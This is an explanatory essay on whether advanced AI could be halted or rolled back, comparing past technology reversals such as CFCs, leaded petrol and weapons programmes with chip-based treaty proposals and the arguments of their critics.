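# Whether AI Could Be Rolled Back: The Conditions Behind Past Reversals, Applied to AI

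## What rolling back a technology means, and six conditions behind past cases

People roll back a technology when they deliberately stop making, holding or using it as they did before. Governments and firms have rolled back leaded petrol and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the ozone-destroying gases used in refrigeration and spray cans. States have destroyed the chemical weapons they declared, and South Africa dismantled its own nuclear bombs. As artificial intelligence (AI) has grown more capable, researchers and politicians have begun to ask whether the world could roll it back if it proved too dangerous to keep. Some think so, because advanced AI depends on scarce chips that very few companies can make. Others think AI has already spread too far, or expect that only parts of it could be rolled back.

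The word "rollback" comes partly from arms control. Foreign Affairs' *Why South Africa Gave Up the Bomb* (1993) described South Africa as the first case of "nuclear rollback", meaning a state giving up nuclear weapons unilaterally and voluntarily. In the wider sense, a rollback can also come from a treaty or a law, but it must remove something already in use.

A halt is less demanding because it stops further development but leaves existing systems alone. Biologists tried one in the mid-1970s, when Paul Berg of Stanford and colleagues published an open letter calling for a voluntary moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which joins genetic material from different organisms, until someone had assessed the risks. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes what followed. Many researchers complied, and a conference at Asilomar in California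 recommended in February 1975 that the pause continue while laboratories prepared safety measures. The halt gave the US National Institutes of Health time to write guidelines, which it issued in June 1976, and the technology went ahead. Cambridge, Massachusetts, then held months of public hearings, adopted stricter rules of its own in February 1977, and soon became a centre of the biotechnology industry.

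Restraint means never building or deploying a technology. Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI law and governance, gives an example in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). The physicist Edward Teller planned a ten-gigaton bomb that was never built. It would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. An unbuilt technology has no customers to win over and no stock to destroy, so restraint is weak evidence that a rollback would work.

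### Four levels of reversal for AI

The core of a modern AI system is a model, a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights through training, in which computers process text, images or practice tasks and adjust the weights slightly, over and over, until the outputs improve. Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips and weeks or months of work. Running the model means using the finished weights to compute an answer to a new question, which takes far less processing each time. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training.

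The processing power used for either job is called compute, and engineers measure it in operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. GPT-3, which the company OpenAI released in 2020, took an estimated 3.14 × 10²³ operations to train. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 law review note, compares that figure with the threshold in a California bill that the state's governor vetoed in 2024, which was 10²⁶ operations, or roughly 300 times as many. The trained model fits on a portable hard drive, since its 175 billion weights take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each.

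"Reversing AI" can mean at least four things. The mildest is model withdrawal, which takes one deployed model out of service. A company can do this alone if the model runs only on its own servers.

A use ban outlaws one application of a technology while the technology stays available. The polygraph, or lie detector, shows how narrow such a ban can be. In the 1920s, a US federal court refused to admit polygraph results as evidence. Yet Issues in Science and Technology notes that by 1983, a congressional research office estimated that employers outside the federal government were running more than a million hiring tests a year. Congress barred most private employers from the practice in 1988, but police forces and federal agencies kept their polygraphs.

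A frontier halt would stop the training of models more capable than the best that exist. Current models would stay in service, so a halt is not strictly a rollback, though many proposals for reversing AI begin with one. A general rollback, which goes furthest, would remove a given level of AI capability from the whole world, including from those who already have it. It would have to reach both the copies of the weights and the chips that can run them or train replacements. We can learn almost nothing about whether a general rollback is possible from a firm retiring an old chatbot.

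### Six conditions and four rollbacks

Six conditions recur in the best-known rollbacks:

- Few holders: only a few actors possess the capability and could use it without anyone else's permission.
- Available substitutes: something else does the job tolerably well.
- Concentrated producers: a few firms make the technology, or an input it cannot do without.
- Verifiability: each party can check that the others have stopped.
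- Low economic dependence: giving the technology up costs little, or costs that people can spread out.
- Shared perception of harm: those who must act agree that the thing is dangerous enough to give up.

CFCs are the case people cite most. In 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that chlorine from CFCs would break down the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), the American company DuPont then had more than half of US production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, in an industry with fewer than half a dozen major producers. DuPont resisted, and a spokesman said that CFC-related industry brought the US economy more than $8 billion a year and employed over 200,000 people. The first restriction was a use ban. Consumers, and then regulators,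 pushed CFCs out of American spray cans in the late 1970s, but by the mid-1980s growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than offset the drop in use.

British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and DuPont backed international limits on CFCs the next year. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required a 50 per cent cut in CFCs, and a revision signed in London in 1990 set a complete phase-out by 2000. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont changed its position largely for financial reasons. Its main CFCs had earned little since the late 1970s. The replacements would sell for five to ten times the price, which customers would never pay while CFCs were legal, so only regulation could create a market for them. Buyers could afford the increase because CFCs made up a small part of the cost of a refrigerator.

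The substitutes were partly a result of the rollback. DuPont had identified candidates by the late 1970s, found them too toxic or too costly, and dropped the research in the early 1980s. It revived the work in 1986 and, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005), spent over $30 million on it in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989. Thirteen producers pooled their testing of alternatives. Falkner calls the 1987 treaty only a partial solution and argues that the later, stricter timetables followed what companies had learned to make. Some of the chemical firms' customers didn't wait for DuPont's replacement. Electronics makers switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that needed no cleaning.

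The CFC phase-out clearly lacked only one of the six conditions, a small number of holders, because people everywhere owned equipment that needed CFCs. Poorer countries, where use was growing fast, joined after richer ones agreed to help pay for the phase-out through a fund. Monitoring relied on production reports and air samples, and years later the samples revealed illegal production of CFC-11.

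Production of ozone-depleting substances fell from over 1.8 million tonnes in 1987 to about 45,000 tonnes by the end of 2010, according to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). In November 2026 the treaty's Ozone Secretariat put the phase-out at 99.5 per cent. Even this rollback is incomplete. Chemical plants still use some CFCs as raw material, and the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) points to larger emissions than scientists had expected. At a meeting that November, governments failed to agree on a package that included measures against illegal trade. The damage also lasts for decades after production stops. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) expects ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over the Antarctic, and Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes new research suggesting that full recovery could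 be delayed by up to a decade.

Countries gave up leaded petrol more slowly, although the harm was clear almost from the start. Chemists at General Motors discovered in December 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and workers at the additive factories began to die soon after the fuel went on sale. Unleaded fuel was available as a substitute, and dozens of countries switched in the two decades after a 1979 study linked lead in children's teeth to lower IQ, but UNEP still counted 117 countries using leaded petrol in 2002. It then worked with campaigners and oil companies to help refineries convert, test children's blood and rebut the belief that unleaded fuel ruins engines. Sub-Saharan Africa had stopped using leaded petrol by 2006. A UNEP official told National Geographic that the last ten countries took another ten years. Algeria's filling stations sold the last of it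 in 2021. Small piston aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

By the end of the campaign against leaded petrol, a single company, Innospec, made the additive. It fought to keep sales going, and in 2010 it pleaded guilty to bribing officials in Indonesia and Iraq. Reformers had a handful of large firms to deal with over CFCs and, in the end, just one over leaded petrol. DuPont expected to earn more from the replacement for CFCs, while Innospec was defending a collapsing market. A rollback is easier to organise when there are few producers, but whether they help depends on what they stand to gain.

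According to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2020), South Africa is the only country to have produced nuclear weapons and then voluntarily given them up. The Independent reported in 1993 that the government decided in 1974 to build a small deterrent, made six devices, and chose to end the programme after F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989. The motives were mainly strategic. The CIA's *South Africa* (1993), an intelligence summary from the day after de Klerk disclosed the programme, attributes the decision to reduced regional threats. The FW de Klerk Foundation's *On the 30th anniversary of decision to dismantle nuclear programme* adds that de Klerk saw no value in such bombs for border wars, and that a 1988 accord had provided for 50,000 Cuban troops to leave Angola.

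South Africa's government alone held the weapons, and no industry relied on them. Verification came only after the weapons were dismantled. When De Klerk made the announcement on 24 March 1993, the bombs no longer existed and officials had destroyed many of the programme's records, so inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had to work backwards. They estimated how much highly enriched uranium the country's pilot plant could have produced and compared it with the amount South Africa had declared. In September 1993, the IAEA found the two consistent. It confirmed the dismantling of all six weapons, and of a half-built seventh, on 19 August 1994, according to South African History Online. Waldo Stumpf, of South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation, wrote that the dismantling was complete before the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 July 1991, but the Nuclear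 Weapon Archive disputes this. South Africa also kept hundreds of kilograms of weapon-grade uranium, now under inspection. Other nuclear states kept their bombs, so the rollback was limited to one country's arsenal.

Chemical weapons come closer to a rollback. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires members to declare their stocks and destroy them under international inspection. Eight states declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agent. The United States destroyed the last of it in July 2023, eleven years after the final treaty deadline. Few states held the weapons, civilian economies did not depend on them, and revulsion at poison gas went back to the First World War. Armies also had other arms and had found gas unreliable. However, production was never concentrated, because many of the ingredients have ordinary industrial uses. Inspectors also verified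 the destruction only of stocks that states chose to declare. Syria joined in 2013 and handed over some 1,300 tonnes, but investigators later concluded that its air force had gone on to use sarin and chlorine.

### Where a condition failed or lapsed

Biological weapons show what can happen without verification. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans them but does not provide for inspectors. The United States had renounced its offensive programme in 1969 and destroyed the stocks. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its own programme, much of it behind a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the programme's existence only in 1992. Throughout those twenty years,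 few countries held biological weapons and dependence on them was low.

The ban on landmines weakened when a condition behind it stopped holding. The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines, and more than 160 states joined it, largely because of the toll on civilians, though Russia, China and the United States never did. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced that they would leave, citing the threat from Russia. Finland had destroyed about a million mines only a decade earlier. Mines were no safer for civilians than before, but these governments now judged the danger of going without them to be greater. The ban was also easy to reverse, because the treaty lets a member at peace leave six months after giving notice and mines are simple to make. A manufacturer would find it harder to return to CFCs, because its customers redesigned their equipment long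 ago.

| Case | Few holders | Substitutes | Concentrated producers | Verifiability | Low dependence | Shared perception of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | No | Partly in 1987, later yes | Yes | Largely | Partly | Yes, after 1985 |
| Leaded petrol | No | Yes | Yes, by the end | Yes | Partly | Yes, but late |
| South Africa's bombs | Yes | No | Yes | Only afterwards | Yes | No |
| Declared chemical weapons | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
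| Soviet biological weapons | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes | On paper |
| Landmines, 2025 | No | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Lapsed |

### How much weight the list can bear

A rollback does not need all six conditions, since five of them were each missing from at least one of the four successes when the decision was made. The sixth, low dependence on the technology, held at least partly in all four, which may matter for AI because businesses are building it into their daily work. But four cases cannot establish a rule, and deciding whether a condition held takes judgment. For example, drivers in 1990 depended heavily on petrol but hardly at all on the lead in it, so the answer changes with which of the two is assessed.

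The conditions don't guarantee success either. The plants that make the explosive material for nuclear weapons are large and inspectors know how to monitor them, no economy depends on warheads, and hardly anyone doubts how destructive a nuclear war would be. Stockpiles have fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000. Yet none of the nine states that hold nuclear weapons has joined the treaty banning them, which has been in force since 2021, because they see no substitute for deterrence that they would trust.

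A bigger weakness of the list is that writers on this subject look for what successful rollbacks had in common and seldom compare them with attempts that failed. The conditions also tend to occur together. A good substitute lowers dependence, a small number of producers makes checking easier, and alarm about harm leads to funding for research into substitutes. Six conditions that each hold or fail give 64 possible combinations, and there are too few past cases to separate their effects. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that political values, scientific knowledge and economic incentives were all necessary to the CFC agreement. They may be right, but a single success cannot show that each was necessary. They also doubted that the model would work elsewhere, and warned that climate policy would face much worse economics.

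The CFC and leaded petrol cases support a more modest use of the list, which is to identify where a rollback of AI would need work. Conditions can change, sometimes because someone sets out to change them. DuPont had no marketable replacement for CFCs in 1980 but was racing to sell one by 1990. For each condition that AI fails today, it is therefore useful to ask how much work it would take to change that and who could do it.

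Maas instead collects technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. They include nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological "death dust", a Soviet forerunner of the internet, and an American plan to put half a billion copper needles into orbit for radio communication. Many people at the time thought some of these were inevitable. He argues that such cases are more common than we think. We remember dangerous weapons and failed treaties, but cancelled projects get little attention and may leave no public record. In hindsight, people also assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked, and that governments would have raced to build it had they seen a chance.

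He acknowledges that motives are hard to recover. Some projects ended because they looked too expensive or redundant, and others because of infighting. He sees real concern about risk, treaty obligations, international standing or public pressure in only a few. Even so, he judges that there has been more restraint than national self-interest would predict.

His correction is fair, but it doesn't show how many cases of restraint have been forgotten, and failed campaigns for restraint are forgotten too. Most of his examples also concern things that nobody had come to rely on. Stopping seems to become much rarer once a technology exists. By his count, states undertook or considered some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them, but only South Africa gave up bombs it had built.

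Maas wrote that restraint by a single country or institution had been easier where a technology needed long development with an uncertain payoff and nothing profitable to sell along the way, where one institution owned the whole effort, or where the public disliked the idea. He found these features absent or weaker in AI, and thought AI also lacked many of the features that had made coordinated weapons bans possible. He was writing in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT gave AI companies a mass-market product, so the point about profits has become stronger. He still considered restraint worth preparing as a fallback. Among other measures, he proposed redirecting investment in the underlying hardware, because early funding choices of that kind may have held back neural networks, the approach behind today's models, by decades.

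## The case that AI can be rolled back while it depends on scarce chips

People who think governments could still stop AI, or even reverse it, rely mainly on two of the six conditions, concentrated producers and verifiability. They start from hardware because software is easy to copy, whereas AI chips are "physical objects which are nice and monitorable", as Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) writes in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025). Staff at MIRI, an American non-profit, have written the most detailed version of the argument.

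AI improves because developers use more compute and better algorithms, and frontier development needs far more compute than an individual or a small firm can buy. A few companies dominate the chip supply. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the most advanced ones. The chips sit in data centres, which are hard to hide because they use so much power. One Nvidia H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts even before cooling. On this view, a few governments could find most of the world's AI chips, control the supply of new ones and stop further development. They could also roll AI back by switching off the chips they found.

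### The draft agreement

In November 2025, four MIRI researchers turned this argument into a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They want to delay superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, until someone knows how to build it safely. They think learning how could take decades, and that building it sooner could cause human extinction.

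The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs are free of oversight. The ban begins at only about three times the compute used to train GPT-3, and developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above that level by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody can predict how much compute will produce a dangerous model. A separate limit of 10²³ operations applies to further training of existing models. Many of these are open-weight, and Scher and colleagues accept that people will go on using them, so the limit is meant only to prevent large modifications.

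To enforce these limits, each country would have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, into declared and monitored sites. Owners would keep their chips and could still run permitted models on them. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect almost no individuals. The 16-chip threshold follows from the training limits. Under good conditions, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ in under three hours.

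The draft also restricts research, which it calls controversial and "normally a bad idea". It does so because better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, by a factor of about three each year on past trends. At that rate, the compute needed falls a hundredfold in a little over four years, and an unmonitored cluster of 16 chips could then do in a week what now takes it two years. The draft would stop or supervise work on stronger general-purpose training methods, on training spread across scattered sites, and on better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

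The United States and China would govern the agreement by consensus, and other countries would join later. Neither could achieve much alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by the two countries without wider enforcement might last a couple of years. Members would not sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to countries outside the agreement. Any state that tried to build superintelligence would face sanctions, then sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on its data centres. As precedents, the paper cites Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

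This agreement would also be harder to leave than the landmine ban. A member would have to give twelve months' notice and, during that time, surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would be difficult to hold a determined state to such terms. North Korea, for example, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

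An appendix sketches how governments could carry out the agreement in six stages. The United States and China would begin by tracking chips and promising not to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then exchange confidential information about their most powerful systems, warn each other of large training runs, and negotiate and test limits before the full agreement took effect. The fifth stage would use the time gained for safety research, and in the sixth the world would build superintelligence. The agreement is meant as a long but temporary halt, and no stage would remove the AI that people already have.

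### What its authors concede

Scher and colleagues believe the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it "today" (late 2025), but warn that progress in AI could make it less effective. Some of that progress may be faster than they assumed. In December 2025 MIRI published an analysis suggesting that the compute needed to match an existing model might fall 60-fold a year. If so, a hundredfold drop would take less than fourteen months. A ban on research could slow this, but a few researchers with ordinary computers would be hard to detect, and Scher described checking such a ban as one of the plan's big question marks.

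The plan also assumes that existing models are safe to run. In August 2025 the MIRI team saw no obvious sign that those models could bring superintelligence much closer. If later ones could, inspectors would have to check what every large cluster was computing, which is much harder than checking whether it is training a new model. Models have become far stronger since 2025, and governments have begun to worry about their use. According to the blogger Scott Alexander's essay *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the US government temporarily banned Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, for fear that hackers and terrorists would use it. Anthropic had to promise extra safeguards before releasing it again. An agreement signed now would probably need tighter rules on running models than the 2025 draft contains.

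The other large caveat is political. Scher and colleagues say that the will to adopt their agreement does not exist. They also list its drawbacks, including the loss of benefits from AI and of the American lead in the technology, and harm to industry and financial markets. In his talk Scher compared the CFC market of the 1980s, worth around $10 billion, with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion. The comparison is rough, because the size of a market and the value of a company's shares are different measures, but the interests at stake are clearly much larger than DuPont's were. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) replies that many policies look politically impossible until suddenly they don't, and that a crisis or a surge of public support could change minds. The Antarctic ozone hole had a similar effect on CFC policy, though CFC producers also stood to profit. A crisis over AI might come too late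 to help.

### Most proposals stop at a halt

MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky has said he would call his 2025 book with Nate Soares a success if it helped bring about a treaty "shutting A.I. down", according to The Decoder's *"If anyone builds it, everyone dies" researchers warn*. The ban they describe is narrower than a full shutdown. In If Anyone Builds It's *Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online supplement to the book, they write that "ChatGPT wouldn't have to go away", but it "wouldn't change quite so often". Self-driving cars could also stay, and medical AI could keep developing under supervision. The better inspectors become at recognising dangerous development, the more other uses of AI they can safely leave alone. Yudkowsky and Soares would also like chips to have kill switches, though they don't think these would solve the problem by themselves.

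A narrow ban should be easier to pass because it takes nothing away from people who already use AI. That also makes it weak support for the claim that AI can be rolled back. If ChatGPT stays in service, the businesses built on it and the data centres that run it keep operating.

Other well-known plans have similar limits. PauseAI, a campaign group, would allow developers to train general systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, only if they could guarantee safety. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* favours building an "Off Switch" (the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI) and using it for an internationally coordinated halt. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents a scenario called Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. "We're not exactly de-growthers," the group's head, Daniel Kokotajlo,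 told Semafor.

### From a halt to a reversal

*Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* (Krueger, 2026) comes much closer to a rollback, proposing to get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. David Krueger, an AI researcher, wants governments to do this under an international commitment that lets countries check on one another. Governments would buy out the companies and pay people to hand in unregistered chips, perhaps at well above the market price. They might also have to monitor people who had worked in the industry, in case they secretly started again. Krueger thinks consumers would lose little except AI itself, since phones and laptops have barely improved in recent years.

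Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips and decided against it. The main advantage would be a longer breakout time, the time a country that broke the agreement would need to build superintelligence. A country that still had chips and factories might succeed before others could react, while one without them might need a decade or more just to rebuild the industry, and would find the work hard to hide. They judged that monitoring could give enough protection while letting people keep the benefits of existing AI. If monitoring worked poorly, the case for destroying the chips would be stronger. For the same reason, the draft already requires inspectors to have chips switched off when they cannot verify how the owners are using them.

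A general rollback would need more than the MIRI draft provides. Governments would have to make companies stop serving their existing models and delete the weights, but that would only affect models the companies still control. To stop people using open-weight models, governments would have to remove the hardware that runs them. The draft's limit of 16 H100s is meant only to make training slow, and it is much too generous for this purpose. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold three copies of a model the size of GPT-3.

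Governments would also have to close the chip factories or hold their output below the rate at which old chips wear out. The short service life of AI chips, usually only a few years, would help, although owners who could not buy replacements would presumably keep their chips longer. Krueger concedes that any such effort would miss some chips and would be harder the further back in computing history governments tried to go. He also expects it to become less effective with each year of delay, as factories spread and the models that can run on leftover chips improve.

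### Would it take a police state?

Critics of a long ban argue that only a global police state could enforce it. They say researchers would move to countries with lax rules, and better algorithms would eventually let people build dangerous AI on a home computer, so enforcing the ban would require monitoring every home computer.

Defenders of a ban answer by pointing to industries that ordinary regulation has stalled. In the United States, no nuclear reactor begun after 1978 entered service until 2023. Regulators' rules made new plants too expensive, without the need for informers or raids, and the rest of the economy kept growing. Yudkowsky and Soares also cite drugs, housing and hairdressing, for which every American state requires a licensing exam. They think much of this regulation is excessive, but take it as proof that governments can hold a technology back.

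The nuclear example is a good reply to the claim that stopping one technology must lead to tyranny, but it is less useful as a model for AI. Regulation was only one cause, since demand for electricity also grew more slowly than utilities had expected. Other countries went on building reactors, and most of the existing American ones kept running. Unlike a reactor, an AI model can also be copied onto a hard drive.

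Alexander compares Plan A's rules for AI chips with American rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax. Manufacturers and pharmacies must register and submit to inspections, which is a nuisance for them and for doctors, but a month's supply costs only about $14. He expects chip rules to make the industry one of the most heavily regulated in the country while hardly affecting anyone outside it. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the world's phones and computers, which nobody could assemble in secret. If production grew enough to change this, governments could tax the devices or require designs that cannot train AI.

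That estimate holds only while algorithms need roughly as much computing power as they do now. Scher and colleagues agree with the critics that, if algorithms keep improving, ordinary computers will eventually become dangerous, and they consider monitoring everyone's computer morally undesirable. They rely instead on the ban on research, which would move the surveillance from the public to AI researchers. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and be stationed inside some of their organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. This would be far from a police state, but those people would lose real freedom for as long as the ban lasted. The paper also argues that the present course is more dangerous to liberty, because between one and ten people at a private company could end up controlling superintelligence.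 That argument will persuade only readers who believe that superintelligence is near and that its makers could control it.

These replies work better for a halt than for a rollback. Plan A would end the training of new open-weight models after 2030, but would not try to find the ones people already have. Alexander contrasts the rules for Xanax with the ban on cocaine, which led to no-knock raids, street searches and drug cartels. A general rollback would outlaw things that many people own and want to keep, so enforcing it could look more like enforcing the cocaine ban. A black market in chips already exists. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

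## The case that spread and dependence have ruled it out

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that stopping AI, or even slowing it much, was "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the formula for building powerful systems is so simple that if one company holds back, others will build them nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going, and nobody has a way to make them stop. He added that AI is worth trillions of dollars a year, and that so much money was making even the simplest regulation difficult.

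People who think it is too late to reverse AI often combine three separate arguments. The first is that nobody can unlearn knowledge once it has spread. The second is that rival states will not give up an advantage unless they can see the other side giving it up too. The third is that societies do not abandon technologies this valuable. Any of these arguments could be right while the others are wrong, and each would rule out something different.

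### Knowledge that has already spread

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make a careful version of the argument about knowledge in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They criticise "nonproliferation", meaning any policy that limits how many people can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls, licences to build models and bans on open-weight models. Many organisations have already published their complete code, data and training methods. Rich companies and states can easily afford to train a leading model, and better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost for everyone else. Governments would therefore need ever harsher restrictions to get the same effect.

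The same two researchers compare AI with nuclear weapons in the institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons has taken inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. It was feasible because they need enriched uranium, which is very hard to get. Kapoor and Narayanan see no such physical bottleneck in AI, and think that rivals, especially states, can match the most advanced AI within months. Limits on access might give defenders some time to prepare, but a single breakthrough that made training cheap could undo those limits.

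They would rather spend the effort on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. That means paying people to report software flaws, helping hospitals and power grids test their defences, and screening orders for synthetic biology more carefully. They point to automated tools that have found security flaws on a superhuman scale for years. Although anyone can download these tools, they became mainly defensive, partly because defenders have deeper access to the systems they are testing.

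The comparison with uranium is the weakest part of this case, because the MIRI plan relies on chips being a similar bottleneck. Kapoor and Narayanan consider chip export controls a modest measure, and object that they do little to contain dangerous capabilities when open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. That is a good reason to doubt that governments could contain what models can already do, but it is less persuasive about models that nobody has trained yet. Followers may catch up quickly partly because the leaders show them what works, and a halt would leave them nothing new to copy.

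Taken literally, the argument about knowledge would also rule out reversals that have happened. Chemists still know how to make CFCs, and South Africa's engineers still knew how to enrich uranium after the country gave up its bombs. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design an atomic bomb from published sources, and they produced a credible design. Most countries still have no bomb, because building one also takes enriched uranium or plutonium.

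AI differs from these cases because a trained model is as easy to copy as the instructions for making it, whereas a factory has to make every kilogram of CFCs. The argument therefore depends on the spread of model copies and hardware, and it gets stronger as algorithms improve.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience partly because they do not expect AI to become a superintelligence beyond human control. They accept that if it did, limiting its spread would look appealing and possibly necessary, and some of their own proposals, such as encouraging open releases, could make matters worse. Someone who shares MIRI's fears could agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that such limits would be hard to enforce and still want to try them.

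### Rivals who cannot see each other stop

Muhammad Amir, a security researcher at Deakin University, thinks geopolitics is defeating even a more modest proposal than a general rollback. The slowdown he considers in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* would apply only to the most capable systems, begin at agreed risk thresholds and be open to checks among the few who can build them. Governments increasingly associate AI with survival and military advantage, and each would have to slow down while suspecting that its rival had not.

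Amir thinks nuclear arms control is the right model for governing AI. Its red lines, declared thresholds and crisis hotlines would carry over, but its means of enforcement would not, because a warhead programme needs rare materials and visible facilities, while AI depends on data, algorithms, chips and talent spread across the world economy. An inspector cannot examine a model the way they can examine a cascade of uranium centrifuges. He adds that within a year of the United States tightening its chip controls, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone, which the controls were meant to prevent.

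That example is weaker evidence than it looks. A phone chip falls far short of a cluster that can train a frontier model, and Amodei writes in a footnote that the export controls "appear to mostly just work". Both accounts could be right, since controls can slow a country without stopping it. The MIRI plan also relies mainly on inspecting data centres, not models.

The argument about rivalry covers two different situations, and a toy example with invented numbers separates them. Suppose a state would rather have a joint halt, worth 3, than race on alone after its rival has stopped, worth 2. A continuing race is worth 1, and stopping alone would be a disaster, worth −5. If the state thinks its rival will stop with probability *p*, stopping is worth 3*p* − 5(1 − *p*) on average, and carrying on is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Stopping is the better choice only if *p* is above 6/7, or about 86 per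 cent, and good inspections could give the state that much confidence.

If the state instead values racing on alone at 4 because it expects to dominate its rival, it does better to keep racing, whatever the rival does. Even perfect inspections won't change its mind. Only a threat of punishment or a change in what it wants could. Amir writes mostly about frightened states, which inspections could reassure, while Amodei's remark about enforcement fits states that want to win. The MIRI draft provides inspections for frightened states and escalating penalties for those that want to win.

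Amodei's own position has since changed. By September 2026 he was calling for AI development to slow down, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported that Amodei went further in December, saying he would support a pause in frontier development if it was global and verifiable and included China. He still opposed stopping unilaterally. He thought a joint pause unlikely and hard to sustain, and a global slowdown more realistic, according to the Turkish agency Anadolu Ajansı in *Anthropic CEO'su Amodei, "Çin de dahil olursa" yapay zekada duraklamayı destekleyebileceğini belirtti* (2026). AI had become neither harder to build nor less profitable since January. Rivalry now seems to be the main obstacle to a halt, at least for Amodei.

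Mistrust between the United States and China is a large obstacle to a joint halt. Amodei's September essay calling for a slowdown also asked Washington to stop the sale of powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. China's commerce ministry called this further proof that the United States wanted "technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei accepted the need to cooperate with China while openly seeking to widen the American lead. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet the following week, but experts said not to expect an agreement (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown*). American control over chips could one day help enforce a joint halt, but for now the United States uses it against China, which makes the trust needed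 for a halt harder to build.

### Technologies too valuable to give up

The boldest statement of the argument about value is *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), by the founders of Mechanize, an American start-up that wants to automate the whole economy. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where people can put up barriers that delay the water's arrival at the bottom but cannot prevent it.

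They first cite inventions that more than one person made at about the same time. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. They also estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained GPT-4. They conclude that inventions come soon after the means to make them exist, regardless of who is working on the problem.

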